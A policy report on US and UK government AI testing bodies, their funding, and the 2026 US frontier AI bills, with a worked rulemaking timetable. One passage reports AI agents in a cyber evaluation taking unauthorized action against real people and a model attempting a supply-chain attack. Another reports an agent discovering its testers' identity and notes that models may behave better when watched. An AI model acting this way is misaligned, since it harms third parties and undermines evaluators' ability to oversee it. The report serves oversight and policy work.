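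Both could prove right, because an adviser can gain influence with the president and lose the freedom to contradict him in public. But a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish unwelcome results, as UK AISI does. One of its senior officials advises the prime minister, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of Britain's signals intelligence agency as interim director. The best sign that the US center had kept its independence would be a published report criticizing a leading American model, but none had appeared by late November.

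### What each body can judge for itself

Both bodies can evaluate an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation, as the DeepSeek study shows. But testers often get the weights only when the public does, and by then the model can't be recalled.

For closed models, both bodies depend on the developer, which decides whether to provide the model, which version, how early and with which safeguards removed. The Mythos retest shows that the version matters, since a favorable report on an early version may not apply to the one customers eventually use. Neither body can demand access and fine a company that refuses, as the European Commission now can. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and a better reputation, but these are weakest when a company expects bad news or is rushing to beat a competitor.

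When UK AISI has access to a model, it can reach its own conclusions about the model's hacking ability. It built both of its cyber ranges, has years of comparable results, and can run long attempts. The US center can also design good tests, as PortBench shows, but it has fewer people to run them and relies on others for part of the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Many of the questions could be used for either harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized the danger.

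The partnership began in February 2025 and produced this first benchmark in October 2026, about 20 months later. An agency with a 60-day deadline would have to use whatever tests already existed. Scale also sells testing services to private companies, so it may have the same conflicts of interest as other contractors.

Testing bodies also need secure environments for their tests, and even UK AISI, the better funded of the two, was not ready for the models it was testing. In 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack. UK AISI has since tightened its security but acknowledged on October 1 that work remained.

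Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April, UK AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual. Developers face the same problem, so they can't fully solve it for the testers.

### What a larger US center would cost

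IFP based its estimates on the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to the center. A limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new US and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little capacity to work with companies or other governments. An equipped version, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million.

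| Part of the equipped version | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running evaluations and tracking AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million |

The equipped version of the center would have about the same budget as UK AISI. IFP calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States, whose government is much larger, spent the same share of its total budget on it as the UK spends on AISI. But budget share is a poor measure of need, since testing GPT-5.5 costs about the same in either country.

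Some of IFP's assumptions may make $84 million too low. It expects evaluations to last many years before they need major updates, freeing the staff who build them for other work. UK AISI's experience suggests otherwise, at least for hacking. Mythos was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and within about four months UK AISI was planning harder ranges. IFP also assumes the top General Schedule salary for all staff. It acknowledges that this is too low for senior technical hires, although the assumption overstates the cost of administrators.

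The Federation of American Scientists' estimate is higher. The group wants an expanded center that could also warn the president directly about AI emergencies and conduct its own safety research. The center would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, plus $67 million to $155 million a year. Much of the difference from IFP's proposal comes from a computing facility that even a hostile government could not break into.

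The secure facility is meant to protect models' weights, which some tests require and which would make the center a target for spies. The federation warns that without enough security, the center could not safely hold weights and would be severely limited in what it could test. The center could keep using developers' servers, but then the developers could see the tests and would control the equipment. For less sensitive work, the federation suggests borrowing capacity from the Energy Department's national laboratories. It expected construction of the secure facility to begin only 12 to 18 months into the project, so even a well-funded center would not have one quickly.

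For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million, including $16 million to test frontier systems quickly, study Chinese models and track AI progress. That is close to IFP's limited version, but officials prepared the request before Mythos came out. Neither the request nor IFP's larger budget would give the center the power to require a developer to hand over a model. The federation recommends that the White House study whether existing law provides that power and report to Congress on what is missing.

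## The US frontier AI bills of 2026: a timetable worked through

Several congressional bills from 2026 would give the government powers the US testing center lacks, such as blocking the release of a dangerous model. None of the main ones had become law by early December. Most measures in the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long time in AI, but a new office would probably need two and a half to three years to write an ordinary rule.

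### From one large draft to several bills

The Great American AI Act came first. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, two days after President Trump signed his order on AI security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would have established the US testing center by statute and moved it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would also have licensed private organizations to audit AI developers.

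According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo an audit every six months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, and Transformer reports that it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

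Lawmakers then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write the center's existing work into law. It would also order a study of whether the center needs more authority or should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise. They worry that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

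Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets heavier duties for developers that spend more on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes two kinds of outside check. Each large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own safety framework. The very largest would also need a licensed organization to assess whether the framework is good enough. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support.

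The last two bills came out in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would check models or developers | Government's power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
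| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors | Developers would not have to follow auditors' recommendations | Discussion draft; lawmakers pursued parts of it separately |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | US testing center | No new power; testing would stay voluntary | House Science Committee took it up in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed organizations | Commerce could suspend or restrict dangerous models | July version went to two House committees; Trahan has released a revision |
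| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Three House members released draft text on December 2 |

The committee referrals come from LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the December dates come from two press releases carried by Targeted News Service, one on the SAFE AI Act and one on the MONITOR Act. Of the three newest bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor.

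Clearing committee does not guarantee a bill a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Money and staff

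The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million for the US testing center. Your AI Reference lists that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

According to Transformer, lawmakers tried to put a similar sum into the AI Security and Innovation Act. A House rule stopped them, because a bill cannot give an agency more than the ceiling of $20 million set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would now give the center that amount, up from roughly $15 million in 2026. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expected the center could then do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

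The Institute for Progress estimates that a senior technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, $20 million would pay for 57 people and $100 million for 285, with nothing left for computing. The SAFE AI Act could use up the smaller budget quickly. Placing five evaluators at each of six developers, for example, would take 30 people and cost $10.5 million a year. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, sets out the bill's penalties and emergency powers but does not mention a budget.

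The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would need fewer government testers because private organizations would do much of the work. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues in a question-and-answer sheet on the Great American AI Act that such organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also pay staff more. But before the first assessment could count, Commerce would still have to write licensing criteria, review applications and be able to notice when a verifier was doing poor work.

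According to PolicyRisk, the July FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most claims over harms they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Lawsuits would therefore do little to keep verifiers careful, and the government would be the main check on their quality. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* questions whether the government would be equipped for that job.

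A bill's regulator would have to recruit under the ordinary federal rules unless the bill provides special hiring authority. The usual law on statutory deadlines would also apply unless the bill sets a penalty for lateness, so a developer waiting for a license could probably sue if the regulator missed a deadline.

### Eighteen months for a new office

Hashim and colleagues write that most SAFE AI Act measures "would not come into effect for 18 months". This is an effective date, when duties begin, rather than a deadline for Commerce to finish its rules. Missing a rulemaking deadline usually delays companies' duties, but an effective date can arrive before the rules are finished, as nearly happened in the European Union.

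Some duties could begin without a rule. Congress could require companies to publish safety frameworks and define in the statute what a framework must contain. But the SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet government safety standards, which companies cannot do until the government writes them.

The timetable below estimates how long a new office would take to turn such standards into a rule, counting from the day the bill becomes law. Eighteen months is about 548 days. In the third column, each step starts only after the previous one ends. In the last column, an existing official leads the office temporarily and existing staff start drafting on the first day, while recruitment continues.

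| Step | Days needed | Finished on day, one step at a time | Finished on day, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a head | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hire the first staff | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Draft the proposal | 300 | 460 | 300 |
| First White House review | 90 | 550 | 390 |
| Public comments | 30 | 580 | 420 |
| Read comments and revise | 380 to 480 | 960 to 1,060 | 800 to 900 |
| Second White House review | 90 | 1,050 to 1,150 | 890 to 990 |

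The table allows 60 days to appoint a head, which is how long the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies to name chief AI officers in 2024. It allows 100 days for hiring, LawAI's estimate for the default federal process. The drafting time is based on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) food safety rule for manufacturers, which took about ten months to draft. Each White House review gets the full 90 days, and comments get 30 days, which is short but common. Atherley found that agencies typically take 500 to 600 days to get from a proposal to a final rule, and the time for revision is what remains of that after subtracting comments and the second review.

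If the office took one step at a time, it would publish its proposal on day 550, two days after the 18-month deadline. The final rule would follow 500 to 600 days later. Overlapping the early steps would save 160 days, but the rule would still be 11 to 15 months late. The usual wait before a rule takes effect would add another month. Even if Commerce published a finished proposal on the day the bill became law, the final rule would come out between days 500 and 600, so it could easily miss the deadline.

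After publishing its proposal on day 390, the office would have 158 days left to catch up. Comments and the second White House review could take 120 of those, leaving 38 days to read the comments, rewrite the rule and explain the changes. If the rule also had to be in effect by day 548, the office would have only eight days for that work.

These are rough estimates based on other kinds of rules, and a determined White House could move faster. The EPA rules in Porat's study cleared their final White House review, on average, well within the limit. Commerce could also start drafting while Congress was still debating, as the FDA did with its food safety rules.

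Other steps could take longer, such as recruiting senior scientists and getting security clearances for staff who handle classified tests. Part of the SAFE AI Act would be especially hard to put into practice. According to Hashim and colleagues, the US testing center could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, the center would need a reliable measure of growth, and even UK AISI has struggled to estimate how fast hacking ability alone is growing.

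### Faster routes

Congress could change the result by giving the office different hiring powers or asking for a different product first.

| Approach | Published on day, one step at a time | Published on day, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 1,050 to 1,150 | 890 to 990 |
| Ordinary rule with instant hiring | 950 to 1,050 | 890 to 990 |
| Interim final rule | 550 | 390 |
| Guidance first | 430 | 270 |

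Direct-hire authority would save less than the full 100 days credited to it in the table. Even if it saved all 100, the ordinary rule would be more than a year late. If hiring and drafting overlapped, faster hiring would not change the date, because drafting would already be under way. It could still improve the rule, since specialists who arrive on day 40 can shape the draft more than those who arrive on day 100.

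An interim final rule would save far more time because the office could publish it straight after the first White House review. With overlap, it would be ready about five months before the 18-month deadline. Congress should authorize this in the bill, since a deadline alone seldom justifies skipping prior public comment. But without that comment, a badly designed test could force a company to withhold a safe model. The office could reduce that risk by asking for information while drafting the rule.

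The estimate for guidance comes from NIST's generative AI profile, which took 270 days, including about five weeks for comments. NIST had a head start, so 270 days may be optimistic. The office would then have to write the binding rule, which would probably not be ready until well after the 18 months ended. But guidance on day 270 would give companies nine months to prepare for an effective date on day 548, and the office could learn from their experience before writing the rule.

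### Whether 18 months is too long

Hashim and colleagues call the wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Recent releases support their concern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available by spring 2026, GPT-5.6 came out in July, and UK AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra in September. If OpenAI kept releasing a model every two to three months, it would release six to nine in 18 months. If Anthropic and Google kept the same pace, the three companies would release 18 to 27, or one every 20 to 30 days.

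Models would also become more capable during the wait. If hacking ability, as UK AISI measures it, kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. The trend has already changed several times and may not last that long, but a draft based on the models available on day 1 could still be badly out of date by day 548.

Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". The White House has already moved faster than any of the bills would. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company can sign a contract that quickly, but there may not be enough competent auditors or agreement on what they should check.

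The electoral calendar is another reason for haste. If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, the 18 months would end in late December 2028, three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. A new Congress and president could use the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule finished that late. On the overlapping timetable, an ordinary rule would not be ready until December 2029 at the earliest, and the next president's officials would be writing it. The Biden administration's "April push" suggests that a careful White House would want its rules done by April 2028. That would give Commerce about ten months, which is only enough time for guidance.

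The main argument for a longer deadline is that it is difficult to define what the law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. AI incidents could be harder to define, since a model may attempt something dangerous during a test without harming anyone. If the definition is vague, some companies will report everything and others almost nothing.

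Good tests also take time; the US testing center's project with Scale AI took 20 months. An error in a binding standard could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, and its developer would almost certainly sue, so Commerce would need a thorough record to defend its decision. When announcing the SAFE AI Act outline, Representative Don Beyer said that Congress should act swiftly but also "get it right", and that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice.

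Detailed rules can also go out of date in a fast-moving field, and an agency may need years to replace them. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards out of the statute. Commerce would set criteria for the verifiers, who could update their own tests as models changed. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is less flexible. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

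### Staged and conditional deadlines

Congress can set different dates for different measures. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, long before most of its other measures began. The July FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days to set up a confidential incident-reporting system, according to PolicyRisk. These stages broadly match the difficulty of the work, because an emergency power needs no rule and a reporting system needs far fewer engineers than a set of safety standards.

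But an emergency power requires someone who can recognize an emergency, and Commerce seems to have made little use of its own testers when it stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026. Congress could require the secretary to obtain a written technical assessment before using the power, or within a few days afterward if the danger is urgent.

Guidance could follow around day 270 and an interim final rule on the most serious risks around day 390, with a full rule after public comment by about day 990. Liability could start at any point, because courts would apply it and Commerce would not have to write standards first. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a reason to be careful while the rules are being written, though compensation comes after the harm and may be useless in a catastrophe.

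A conditional deadline depends on an event instead of a fixed date. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. This matters because the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (about 1,095 days), while an ordinary federal rule could take 1,050 to 1,150 days. If the override had begun immediately, it could have expired at about the time the first federal rule appeared.

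Congress could also start companies' duties six months after Commerce published its standards. That would guarantee time to prepare, but a reluctant administration could delay the duties indefinitely by never finishing the standards. A final start date would prevent this if Congress also wrote simple fallback requirements into the statute, as the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in 1993 for laws with automatic penalties. The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal also combined a conditional start with a final start date.

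Another option is to start the agency's deadline only when Congress funds the work. This would avoid repeating the unfunded deadline for Yucca Mountain, but it would let a later Congress quietly block the law by leaving the office unfunded. The option is therefore safer for rules that the office must write than for duties that companies could begin without it.

The hardest choice is what happens when an evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a different federal framework from June 2026, under which the US testing center would have to evaluate models before release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the center had too few staff or too many models to test, a dangerous model could therefore be released before its evaluation was finished.

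Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a late decision would normally keep the model off the market. Understaffing would delay safe models, so developers would have a strong reason to want the office properly funded. They might accept user fees like those drug companies pay, although tying fees to deadlines could encourage last-minute approvals like those at the FDA.
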